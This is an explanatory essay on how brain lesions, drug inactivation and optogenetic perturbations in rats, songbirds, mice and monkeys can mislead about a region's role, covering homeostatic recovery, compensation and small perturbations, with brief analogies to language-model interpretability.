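Unlike a damaged language model, a damaged brain begins to adjust within hours, so researchers can compare an animal's behavior just after it loses part of its brain with its behavior days later. If a skill fails at first and then returns without practice, the early failure may reflect the sudden disturbance to the rest of the brain more than the missing part's normal function.

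### A skill that survives without motor cortex

Researchers in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a water reward. Each rat developed its own precise routine of movements to time the two presses.

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) found in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* that destroying the motor cortex of trained rats had no discernible effect on this skill. The rats still used their old routines on the first day of training after the lesion. However, rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn the precise movements. This learning experiment used 11 rats with lesions and 15 without, according to slides from a talk by Ölveczky (2015).

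Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" circuits deeper in the brain, which then carry out the finished skill alone. The dorsolateral striatum, which receives signals from the motor cortex, may be one of these circuits. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum during motor skill learning and execution* reports that rats without this region also failed to master the task, even after 30,000 trials.

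### Silencing the same area for a few hours

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Ölveczky's laboratory found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex affected rats differently from permanently destroying it. Rats could no longer perform a lever-pressing task after an injection of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours. During one injection, Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

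Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied the discrepancy systematically. They injected 100 nanolitres of muscimol, at a concentration between 1 and 25 millimolar, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. They tested the rats 1.5 hours later, for only ten minutes, so that the animals had little chance to find another way of doing the task.

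A trial counted as successful if the interval between presses was within 20 per cent of the target. Muscimol sharply reduced the share of successful trials and disrupted the rats' usual paw movements, while injections of salt solution had no detectable effect.

The drug probably did more harm than the lesions despite affecting less tissue. The lesions in the earlier study removed more than 23 cubic millimetres of tissue. Otchy and colleagues estimate that their injections affected a much smaller volume, because larger doses in other studies had spread through only about 4 to 14 cubic millimetres.

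Stimulating the motor cortex also disrupted the skill. In five other rats, the researchers made some of its neurons sensitive to light, then switched on a light at the first lever press. One-second and 50-millisecond pulses both made the rats worse at the task, although neither caused any visible movement in a resting rat.

These results did not show what had gone wrong elsewhere in the brain. Nobody had mapped the circuits that carry out the lever-press skill, so the researchers could not record from them while the motor cortex was silenced. They therefore repeated the comparison in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood.

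### Song without Nif

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song, which each adult repeats in nearly the same form. A brain area called HVC is essential for song and probably generates its timing. HVC receives excitatory input from a smaller area called Nif.

Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds by injecting 27 to 36 nl of a toxin. The birds started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were similar to those from before the lesion. They could not have relearned the song by practising, because they had not sung in the meantime.

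In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif by injecting 27 nl of 50 mM muscimol on each side. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the unstructured babbling of young finches. Their syllable lengths were similar to those of birds without HVC, which suggested that silencing Nif had stopped HVC from working properly.

To check whether muscimol had leaked into HVC, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and it had no effect on song. An earlier study by another group had found no obvious change in adult song after silencing Nif. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative because it is unclear how much drug the birds received.

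The researchers next recorded from HVC while destroying Nif. They implanted electrodes in 11 birds and passed a current through Nif on one side for 30 to 40 seconds. This destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif in four birds, and the main results came from those four.

In these four birds, HVC's background activity dropped sharply right after the lesion, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 ± 1.5 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 37 per cent of the drop remained after 3.4 hours and 5 per cent after 10 hours. An experimenter who tests an animal 20 minutes after silencing an area would therefore be testing it while activity in the downstream area was near its lowest.

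The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average. Some of their first songs were severely degraded, and the pattern of activity in HVC was very different from before, even during recognisable songs. Song was back to normal by the second day. By the third day, the remaining difference in HVC's activity was no larger than the normal drift in such recordings.

Background activity in HVC recovered faster than song, so a normal overall level of activity was not enough for HVC to work normally. The timing pattern of its activity during song recovered mainly overnight, and the strength mainly during the day.

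### How HVC could recover by itself

Neurons tend to keep their activity within a certain range, for example by becoming easier to excite when their input falls. Researchers call this homeostatic regulation. Otchy and colleagues built a computer model to test whether this regulation could restore song without relearning.

The model represented HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each group excited the next, so one run of activity along the chain stood for one song. The voltage *V* of each neuron followed:

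*C* d*V*/d*t* = *g*(*V*₀ − *V*) + chain input + Nif input + noise

Here *C* is the neuron's capacitance, *g* is its leak conductance (how easily charge leaks out), and *V*₀ is its resting voltage of −60 millivolts (mV). The neuron fired a burst when *V* reached −50 mV.

In the model, the average Nif input was 97 nanoamperes per square centimetre and *g* was 0.1 millisiemens per square centimetre. Dividing the first by the second gives an average voltage rise of about 1 mV, a tenth of the 10 mV a neuron needed to fire. Yet when the researchers removed this input, many neurons no longer reached the threshold. Activity travelled more slowly along the chain and often stopped before the end.

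Under the homeostatic rule, a neuron's threshold fell by 0.001 mV if it stayed silent throughout a run and rose by the same amount if it fired too much. At this rate, a silent neuron would need about 1,000 runs to make up for a loss of 1 mV. Over several thousand runs, the chain recovered. Two other rules, which adjusted the leak or the strength of the neuron's inputs, had similar effects.

The model predicted that birds would sing more slowly and break off more songs after losing Nif, and the researchers found both changes. This is modest support for homeostasis, since they had chosen the model's settings to approximate their results and could not rule out other mechanisms. Recovery was also not quite complete, as the song of birds without Nif on either side was still slightly slow after seven days.

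### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues concluded that Nif and the motor cortex play permissive roles in the skills they tested, supplying necessary activity but no essential information. By contrast, they call a circuit instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that the system carrying out the behaviour cannot get elsewhere.

The threshold unit described earlier, with its constant input *b* and informative input *s*, shows why recovery without practice is evidence for a permissive role. Without *b*, the unit never fires, but if homeostasis lowers its threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, it again fires exactly when *s* is 1. No change of threshold can make up for the loss of *s*, because without *s* the unit either always fires or never fires.

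A circuit's role depends on the behaviour being studied. Nif supplies information that young birds need to learn a song by imitation, and the motor cortex is needed to learn the lever-press skill. So a lesion that leaves an adult's skill intact doesn't show that the area does nothing.

Later work from the same laboratory found that the motor cortex can be necessary for performance too. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, trained rats to press three levers in a given order. Six rats practised a single order until it was automatic. Removing their motor cortex had little lasting effect, except in one rat that used an unusually contorted posture to reach the levers.

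Seven other rats followed lights that indicated which lever to press next, or repeated an order they had recently been shown. After the lesion, their success rate fell to about chance and did not fully recover within a month. They could still press single levers, so the motor cortex seems to have been necessary for putting the movements in the right order.

Mizes and colleagues also found that an automatic sequence became vulnerable to motor cortex lesions when rats practised it alongside the light-guided task. Whether the same movements depend on motor cortex can therefore vary with what else the animal has learned. This fits a broader warning in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (Wolff and Ölveczky, 2018) that such experiments can be hard to interpret when functions are spread over large networks. The results may not carry over directly to primates, which rely more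 on motor cortex for basic movements than rats do.

### Weaker disturbances of the same circuits

If sudden silencing misleads because it is too strong, weaker silencing should mislead less. Otchy and colleagues ran several experiments that are relevant to this prediction, although they did not set out to test it.

| Stronger disturbance | Weaker disturbance | Result of the weaker one |
|---|---|---|
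| 25 mM muscimol in motor cortex | 1 mM in the same rat | The rat engaged with the task but was still impaired |
| One second of light on motor cortex (5 rats) | 50 milliseconds (3 rats) | Significant impairment, but smaller |
| 27 nl of muscimol on each side of Nif | 9 nl (2 birds) | Song degraded about as severely |

The rat that received 1 mM, one twenty-fifth of the usual concentration, provides the most direct comparison. That dose disrupted its performance, but when the researchers later destroyed its motor cortex completely, they found no effect on the skill ten days afterwards. However, they had lowered the concentration because this rat succeeded on very few trials at 25 mM, so 1 mM may not have been a low dose for such a sensitive animal.

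The dose did matter, since two rats given 200 or 400 nl of muscimol made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. But the misleading effect persisted at every weaker dose in the table.

These disturbances may not have been mild for the individual neurons. A smaller injection could silence fewer neurons but still silence each one just as completely. The light was too weak to make a resting rat move, but it changed the activity of about 69 per cent of the neurons the researchers recorded in two anaesthetised animals. That figure is probably too high, because neurons that responded to light were easier to find. The experiments are therefore evidence against using small doses of silencing or stimulation, but they do not test noise that stays well within a neuron's natural variation.

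The recordings from HVC suggest that reducing the dose makes an off-target effect smaller without separating it from the effect the researcher wants to measure. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less HVC's activity resembled its earlier pattern (correlation −0.91). Even with a smaller lesion, the change in song came from the disturbance of HVC. A smooth dose-response curve doesn't rule out an off-target effect, since a permissive area can also produce such a curve.

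In this study, complete, permanent lesions were a better guide than temporary inactivation to what Nif and the motor cortex contribute to an established skill. HVC had returned to near-normal activity by the time the researchers judged the song after a lesion, whereas even a small injection took effect before HVC could adjust.

### When a lasting lesion hides a role

The effects of a lesion can also become misleading over time, because other parts of the brain can take over the missing part's job. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes an example from saccades, the quick eye movements that shift the gaze. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes.

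Destroying either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs an animal's saccades only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment. This suggested that the two areas form independent pathways, either of which is enough to produce saccades. If so, stimulating the frontal eye field should still move the eyes when the colliculus is silenced.

Researchers tested this by silencing the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Stimulating the frontal eye field then produced a saccade only about half the time, and the eyes' landing points varied more than usual. Bell and Bultitude interpret this to mean that one pathway can compensate for the loss of the other, but only after a delay. The permanent lesions had hidden how much the two areas normally work together.

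The lidocaine result is open to the same doubt as the Nif result. Suddenly losing the colliculus may have disturbed the brainstem circuits that both areas drive. The lasting deficit after lesions to both areas shows that at least one of them must be present, but not what each contributes in an intact animal.

Temporary disruption and lasting damage can have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite studies of people in which lasting damage to the frontal eye field impaired the ability to suppress eye movements, while temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses improved it.

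Some lesions mislead simply because removing brain tissue by suction often cuts nerve fibres that only pass through it. Monkeys that lost their orbitofrontal cortex this way struggled to learn that the rewards for two objects had been swapped. Monkeys with toxin lesions, which kill neurons but spare passing fibres, did not. Removing a small strip of tissue by suction, to cut the fibres, reproduced the deficit. However, both kinds of lesion left monkeys unable to adjust their choices after eating their fill of one food, so this second deficit probably came from losing the orbitofrontal cortex itself.

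### Deficits that change over time in auditory cortex

Researchers have silenced or removed the auditory cortex in many species, so the methods can be compared across tasks. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, found that deficits tend to be worst soon after the damage and often keep changing long afterwards. The table shows their ratings of the deficits in rodents, combining results for primary auditory cortex and larger areas around it.

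| Task | After a permanent lesion | During temporary inactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a sound | None | Mild to severe |
| Telling two frequencies apart | None to mild | Mild to severe |
| Detecting a gap in a sound | Moderate | Moderate |
| Telling apart sounds that change over time | Moderate to severe | Severe |
| Telling apart natural sounds | Moderate | Mild to moderate |

The two methods disagree most on the simplest tasks. This could be because areas below the cortex can detect a sound or judge its frequency on their own, but are disturbed when the cortex is suddenly silenced. For more complex sounds, deficits persist after lesions too, so the auditory cortex probably does something that other areas cannot easily take over. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in dose, the exact area they targeted and how they trained the animals.

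A lasting lesion also differs from an inactivation in more than duration. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study in which mice recovered the ability to distinguish pure tones within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover it over the same number of hours when researchers kept the cortex silent with light.

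Slonina and colleagues suggest that this difference could arise because reversible methods usually leave some activity in the target area. Other areas may continue to respond to that activity as they would to normal input, even though it no longer carries information about the sound. This resembles spoofing in language models, where a replacement activation does harm by supplying the wrong information. If the suggestion is right, partial silencing could be more misleading than complete removal, because the rest of the brain would be less likely to switch to another source.

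### Recovery does not prove that an area was idle

Slonina and colleagues mention the argument that recovery from a lasting lesion is a hallmark of a permissive role. But they point out that other circuits could take over from an area that was originally instructive, because brains are adaptable. An animal can also solve a task in a new way, for example by listening for a different cue.

Otchy and colleagues' definition makes this problem harder to see, because they call a circuit instructive only if its information is "not otherwise available" to the system. By that standard, an area that normally guides a behaviour would not count as instructive if a backup could replace it. Quintana and colleagues call an area instructive whenever it normally supplies the information, which is more useful for a researcher who wants to know what the intact brain does.

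*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that compensation can be very fast. The researchers studied the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose neurons become active while a monkey decides where to look. Four monkeys judged either which way a cloud of dots was moving or which of two targets had appeared first, and answered with an eye movement to the left or right.

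The researchers silenced LIP on one side of the brain, using muscimol in three monkeys and a genetic method in the fourth. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. This bias faded and had almost disappeared after 500 trials, although recordings showed that the tissue was still silent. In the monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

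Two earlier studies had found little or no bias after silencing LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues think those studies silenced too little of the area, leaving neighbouring neurons to compensate, and may have missed an effect that lasted only through the early trials. They conclude that a null result does not rule out a causal role.

The fading bias could also reflect homeostasis, since HVC recovered while Nif was still missing, but another test makes this less likely. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the same side as the silenced area. A general readjustment of downstream areas should have reduced this preference too. The monkeys seem to have compensated specifically on the task they had been practising, although the two tests may depend on partly different circuits.

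Results from barrel cortex, which processes signals from a rodent's whiskers, are similarly ambiguous. According to Quintana and colleagues, silencing it impaired performance on a whisker task, while animals with permanent lesions recovered in about two days, but only with experience of the task. The recovery of song and lever pressing did not require such experience. The need for experience could mean that the animals learned to use another area, but the study could not determine whether barrel cortex had been permissive or instructive.

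### Silencing, recovery and silencing again

Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations by making the loss long-lasting but reversible. They trained 13 mice to lick when they saw a faint striped pattern, and used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) in three stages:

| Stage | When V1 was silent | Performance without V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent, 6 days | A third of trials, in random order | Severely impaired |
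| Persistent, 6 days | The whole session, about 57 minutes | Recovered to about normal |
| Intermittent again, 4 days analysed | A third of trials | Impaired again |

In the last stage, V1 was available again on most trials, and the deficit from silencing it returned immediately. Silencing V1 should have had no effect by then if it had only kept another area active, since that area should have adjusted during the persistent stage, or if the mice had permanently relearned the task with a different circuit. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 normally supplies the information for this task, and that mice use another source only when V1 stays silent for long enough.

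Disrupting either V1 or Nif causes an early deficit followed by recovery, although only V1 appears to be instructive. Neither the deficit nor the recovery is therefore enough to show whether an area is instructive.

If a downstream area had adjusted to the loss of V1 in each persistent session and then returned to normal overnight, when V1 was active, the mice should have performed poorly at the start of each session. Instead, their success rate in the first fifth of a session was similar to that at the end of the previous one. This check could have missed an adjustment that took less than about ten minutes. But when the researchers first switched to persistent silencing, halfway through a session, performance did not clearly improve during the remaining half. It had recovered by the next day, even though V1 had been active in between. Learning explains this recovery better than homeostasis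 does, because a downstream area would have had no missing input to adjust to overnight.

The light did not silence V1 completely. In recordings from three mice, persistent light reduced its activity by 76 per cent, so the animals might have learned to use what remained. But seven other mice also recovered much of their performance after the researchers removed V1 on one side, which suggests that other areas can support the task. Their recovery was incomplete, and it is unclear why, because the lesion had also killed many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus. Reversible silencing avoids such lasting damage and lets researchers test whether an animal uses an area again once that area is working.

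## Partial, brief and weak perturbations in animals

A disturbance of a living brain can be small because it affects few cells, lasts a short time or changes each cell's firing only a little. Each kind of small disturbance affects the rest of the brain differently. Low doses of muscimol in rats and songbirds may have silenced fewer neurons than higher doses would, but silenced each one just as strongly.

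### Partial suppression in visual cortex

In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) tested whether suppressing a small patch of V1 disturbs the neurons around it. They gave excitatory neurons in two monkeys a protein that suppresses firing when light reaches it. The monkeys then looked for striped patterns of varying contrast, and on half the trials the researchers shone light on the upper layers of V1 for 300 milliseconds.

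The light suppressed firing only partly. Andrei and colleagues report that firing near the light fell by 24.9 per cent, but their average rates, 18.1 spikes per second without light and 11.6 with it, give a fall of 36 per cent. Averaging the percentage changes of individual neurons could explain the difference.

They also recorded about 300 micrometres away, and found 214 single neurons or small groups whose firing changed significantly with the light. These fell into four types:

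| Type | Response to faint patterns | Response to strong patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaker | Weaker | 42.5% |
| 2 | Stronger | Weaker | 28.5% |
| 3 | Weaker | Stronger | 20.1% |
| 4 | Stronger | Stronger | 8.9% |

The shares cover only neurons that the light affected, so they don't show how much of the surrounding tissue changed. But more than half of these neurons fired more at some contrasts, although the light could only suppress firing. Stray light is an unlikely cause of the changes in distant neurons, because they occurred only when a pattern was on the screen. The distant neurons that fired less also began to do so after 93 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds for neurons at the light.

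A neuron near the patch can lose both excitation and inhibition. If the patch normally supplies it with 5 units of excitation and, through other cells, 3 units of inhibition, halving both reduces the neuron's net input by 1 unit. If the amounts are reversed, halving both raises its net input by 1 unit. In a simple computer model, Andrei and colleagues produced all four types by varying only how strongly the visual pattern drove the local network's input to a neuron.

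The effect on behaviour was also mixed. Across sessions and contrasts, the light made detection significantly worse in 31.6 per cent of cases and better in 26.3 per cent. In the ten sessions where most of the distant neurons were type 1, the monkeys reported the faintest patterns on 9.3 per cent of trials with light and 19.5 per cent without it (*p* = 0.04). In the other 11 sessions, the light had no significant effect on these patterns (*p* = 0.40).

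Andrei and colleagues conclude that the light consistently impaired detection only when it lowered activity at both sites. The evidence for this is weaker than their recordings, because they tested several contrasts, and a significant result in one group of sessions but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Still, a researcher who had averaged over all the sessions without recording from the neighbouring tissue could easily have concluded that this patch of V1 hardly matters for detection.

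Partial suppression therefore did not keep the surrounding network in its usual state. Each neuron's firing may have stayed within the range that visual patterns normally produce, but with the light on, some neurons responded as if the pattern were fainter and others as if it were stronger. That combination probably never occurs in ordinary vision. Swapping individual activations between inputs in a language model creates the same kind of mismatch.

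### Silencing a few cells in the hippocampus

A disturbance limited to a few per cent of the cells can also affect others. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, describe an experiment on CA1, a part of the hippocampus where many neurons fire only when an animal is in a particular place. Researchers tagged about 6 per cent of the CA1 neurons in mice that had been active in one enclosure, and used light to silence these neurons when the mice returned. Other neurons that had been quiet there became active and formed an alternative map of the same place.

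The researchers recorded from 1,083 neurons in five mice:

| Effect of light | Neurons | Spikes per second, light off | Spikes per second, light on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced | 133 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| More active | 332 | 0.84 | 1.97 |
| Little change | 618 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

For every neuron that fell silent, two and a half others became more active. Average firing, weighted by the number of neurons in each group, rose from 0.79 to 1.06 spikes per second, so silencing a few cells increased the total activity of the recorded population by about a third. Control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no such switch.

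Over six days of repeated silencing, the replacement neurons became more active in the enclosure even when the light was off, while the tagged neurons became less active. In another experiment, the researchers used the same method in a compartment that mice had learned to associate with cocaine. Thirteen mice lost their preference for the compartment, while 16 control mice kept theirs.

This might be useful for treating addiction, but it makes it harder to infer what the tagged neurons normally do, because the mice's behaviour after the silencing depended on both the loss of the original map and the replacement map. The experiment did reveal a set of neurons that could take over, much as removing the main name mover heads from GPT-2 exposed their backups.

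### Chosen cells and random cells

The choice of cells can matter more than their number. Denny and colleagues compare several studies of the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus:

| Disturbance of the dentate gyrus | Forming a memory | Recalling it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion or silencing of the region | Often impaired | Not impaired |
| Silencing 6–9% of cells, chosen because they were active during learning | Impaired | Impaired |
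| Silencing a similar share of randomly active cells | Not impaired | Not impaired |

Silencing cells at random failed to reveal a role that silencing chosen cells did reveal, perhaps because if a memory involves 6 per cent of the cells, silencing a random 6 per cent will on average leave 94 per cent of the memory's cells working. The result was similar in the amygdala, which is important for fear. Killing a small group of neurons that researchers had biased towards storing a fear memory abolished the memory, while killing a random group of the same size had no effect.

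It is harder to explain why recall survived the loss of the whole dentate gyrus but not the loss of a few chosen cells. After a partial loss, the remaining cells may send a misleading signal, and other areas may take over only when the whole region is silent. Slonina and colleagues raised this possibility for auditory cortex.

Calling the chosen cells necessary is therefore risky. A recent review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, says the weaker recall after silencing them demonstrates that memory retrieval needs them. Yet if an animal can recall a memory without any of the dentate gyrus, it can do so without these cells too. The cells may well help an intact mouse recall the memory, but that doesn't make them necessary. The comparison is also indirect, because the results come from separate studies that used different methods and silenced cells for different lengths of time. Denny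 and colleagues recommend asking under what conditions the dentate gyrus is necessary instead of whether it is.

Activation shows a similar contrast. Activating most of the dentate gyrus impaired both learning and recall. Activating only the 4 to 6 per cent of cells that had been active during learning made mice behave as if they remembered the event. The smaller disturbance was more informative, and it also more closely resembled activity the brain had produced itself.

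### Brief silencing and recovery

A strong disturbance can be informative if it is brief and researchers record what happens afterwards. For example, in experiments on movement planning, mice felt a stimulus, waited, and then licked left or right. During the wait, activity in their premotor cortex indicated which way they would lick.

When researchers silenced the premotor cortex on one side of the brain during the wait, the activity representing the planned movement quickly recovered. It did not recover when they silenced both sides. Recovery after one-sided silencing depended on input from the other hemisphere, so each side can correct the other. As with the OR gate, the researchers had to disturb both parts to see how much the system relied on them.

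Silencing both sides made the direction of later licks random. Premotor activity averaged over trials no longer distinguished left from right, but activity on any single trial still predicted which way the mouse would lick. The plan had apparently survived, with the network settling into one of two states, sometimes the wrong one. Averaging hid this, as it did in the earlier two-state example.

A lasting lesion could not have revealed this, because the silenced tissue has to start working again before it can recover its plan. The silencing was useful because it ended quickly and the researchers could compare the recovery with what different kinds of network would do, although it was neither weak nor natural.

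The result may also depend on the individual animal. Later simultaneous recordings from both hemispheres showed unexpected variation between mice. In some mice, a disturbance in one hemisphere did not spread to the other. Pooling data across animals could hide this difference.

### The effect of one extra spike

The smallest disturbance a neuron can cause is a single extra spike. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated how far its effects spread in the barrel cortex of anaesthetised rats.

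They injected tiny currents into 40 neurons and measured how much each one changed the chance of a spike. From this they calculated that one input from another neuron typically raises the chance of an extra spike by 0.019. A neuron in this area connects to about 1,500 others, so:

extra spikes caused by one spike ≈ 1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28

The estimate of 28 extra spikes per added spike has a large uncertainty, plus or minus 13, but even the low end is well above 1. Extra excitation and extra inhibition increasingly cancel, which stops the extra spikes from multiplying 28-fold at every step and reaching about 17 million after five. Even so, the network's exact pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been without the perturbation.

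The average firing rate changes much less. To check their estimate, London and colleagues triggered about 13,000 single spikes in ten neurons and recorded from nearby neurons. In the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, the rate rose by about 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second per neuron, close to the predicted 0.04 to 0.08.

Whether an extra spike counts as a mild disturbance therefore depends on what the researcher measures. The spike greatly changes which neurons fire and when, but barely changes average firing rates. London and colleagues argue that the cortex probably carries information mainly in average rates, because precise spike patterns would be too vulnerable to noise.

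The new pattern of spikes does not have to be abnormal either. In a network this sensitive, ordinary noise constantly changes the pattern, so the altered pattern may be just as typical as the original. Comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one shows how sensitive the network is. To show that the disturbed run was unnatural, researchers would have to compare it with the range of runs that occur without intervention.

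### Adding six spikes to one neuron

Neurons in V1 respond best to stripes at a particular angle. In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) used a slightly larger disturbance to test whether a neuron excites or suppresses others that prefer the same angle. Excitation would amplify the signal, whereas suppression would make similar neurons compete, reducing repetition in what they represent.

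The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time in awake mice viewing faint stripes. In separate recordings under anaesthesia, the same kind of stimulation added about six spikes over a quarter of a second. The activated neurons responded slightly less than they did to their preferred pattern, so the stimulation kept each one within its normal range. As a control, the researchers aimed the light at places without a light-sensitive neuron.

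They stimulated 518 neurons and measured the effect across 153,689 pairs of neurons. On average, stimulating a neuron suppressed its neighbours, especially those with similar preferences. When the stripes matched the stimulated neuron's preferred angle, the other neurons' response to that angle and the accuracy with which their activity identified it both fell by about 2 per cent.

These results favour competition over amplification, although the small share of neurons with the most strongly correlated activity did excite one another. Removing a neuron or the whole patch and looking for a deficit would not have distinguished the two ideas so directly, because either kind of circuit might work less well when damaged. This is probably the best example here in favour of a small disturbance, because it left the circuit working, stayed within the neuron's natural range, and gave evidence about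 how the neuron's activity affects its neighbours.

But the experiment also shows how much data a small disturbance can require. The typical effect on another neuron was only 2.1 per cent of that neuron's variation from trial to trial. Averaging *n* trials reduces the noise to 1/√*n* of its original size, so for the noise to be no larger than the effect:

*n* ≈ 1/0.021² ≈ 2,300

Chettih and Harvey estimated that they needed about 2,500 repeats for each pair, but they had only 150 to 200. They could therefore say little about any individual pair, and drew their conclusions by pooling more than 10,000 pairs in each experiment. Researchers can use pooling to find a rule that holds across a population, but not to learn what one unusual neuron does.

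Small effects may not predict large ones either. When many neurons were suppressed at once in the monkeys, the most common response in the surrounding tissue was a decrease in activity, although we might expect an increase if each neuron mostly suppresses its neighbours. The results don't conflict, because the experiments differed in species and layers studied, and the monkey recordings were about 300 micrometres from the light, a distance at which excitation and suppression roughly balanced in the mice. But neither result could have been predicted from the other.

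### Pushing activity along its natural patterns

Some neuroscientists argue that a perturbation should follow patterns of activity the brain itself produces. In 2017 Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz described this geometrically, with the firing rates of *n* neurons as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Natural activity visits only a small part of that space because the neurons' firing rates tend to rise and fall together. If a perturbation stays within that part, the brain could have reached the resulting state by itself, so the response should reflect how the brain normally uses that state. Otherwise, the response may show only how the brain reacts to a state that never occurs naturally.

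*Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation* (2022) provides evidence that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light to excite neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys for 200 milliseconds while the animals prepared and made reaching movements. The light moved the population's activity further than the largest distance between any two states it visited during normal reaching, but this displacement faded soon after the light went off. The monkeys' reaches did not change, apart from a modest delay in starting when the light coincided with the signal to move.

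Electrical stimulation of the same areas had more varied and longer-lasting effects, and in some cases changed the reach. The reach changed more when stimulation distorted task-related activity patterns. O'Shea and colleagues conclude that a small set of directions governs how activity develops during a reach, and that stimulation affects movement only to the extent that it changes activity along those directions.

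However, these were not simply the directions in which natural activity varies most. The light moved activity along the directions of greatest variation more than a random push would have done, and the displacement still faded quickly. A system with two variables shows how this can happen:

d*a*/d*t* = −10*a* + 50*b*

d*b*/d*t* = −0.1*b*

Here *a* quickly settles at about five times *b*, while *b* changes slowly. Nearly all the variation in a recording of normal operation would therefore be in *a*, and *b* would look almost irrelevant, even though a small push to *b* has a more lasting effect than a larger push to *a*. If a researcher pushes *a* up by 5, 95 per cent of the change is gone after 0.3 units of time, and *b* does not change. Pushing *b* up by 1 soon raises *a* by nearly 5, and both then take about 10 units of time to fall to a third of their peak.

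A perturbation that roughly resembles a natural pattern can therefore leave out the part that matters. To imitate the pattern here, the researcher would have to move *a* and *b* together in the right proportion, which takes fairly precise recordings and equally precise control over individual neurons.

Even with perfect control, a researcher who uses only natural patterns also can't tell which of two neurons affects behaviour if they always fire together, because every natural perturbation changes both. In the example, pushing *a* and *b* together would show that the pattern affects behaviour, but the researcher would have to push them separately, which is unnatural, to find that *b* drives the behaviour.

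### A comparison that remains to be made

None of these experiments compared weak random disturbance with full silencing of the same site. The dentate gyrus studies come closest, since they include both silencing of a small random share of cells and silencing of the whole region. But these were separate studies, and the researchers silenced the random cells instead of changing their firing only slightly.

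A direct test would randomly vary the firing of a group of neurons within their natural range on some trials and silence the same neurons completely on others, while recording from the areas they connect to. Researchers already have some of the necessary control. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues precisely varied the number of neurons they activated in mouse barrel cortex while recording from the surrounding network, to find the least activity a mouse can perceive.

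The number of trials needed could be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Suppose an animal normally gets 80 per cent of trials right. If silencing lowers this to 50 per cent, about 20 trials with silencing and 20 without are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If a weak disturbance lowers it to 79 per cent, reaching the same ratio takes about 13,000 trials of each kind.
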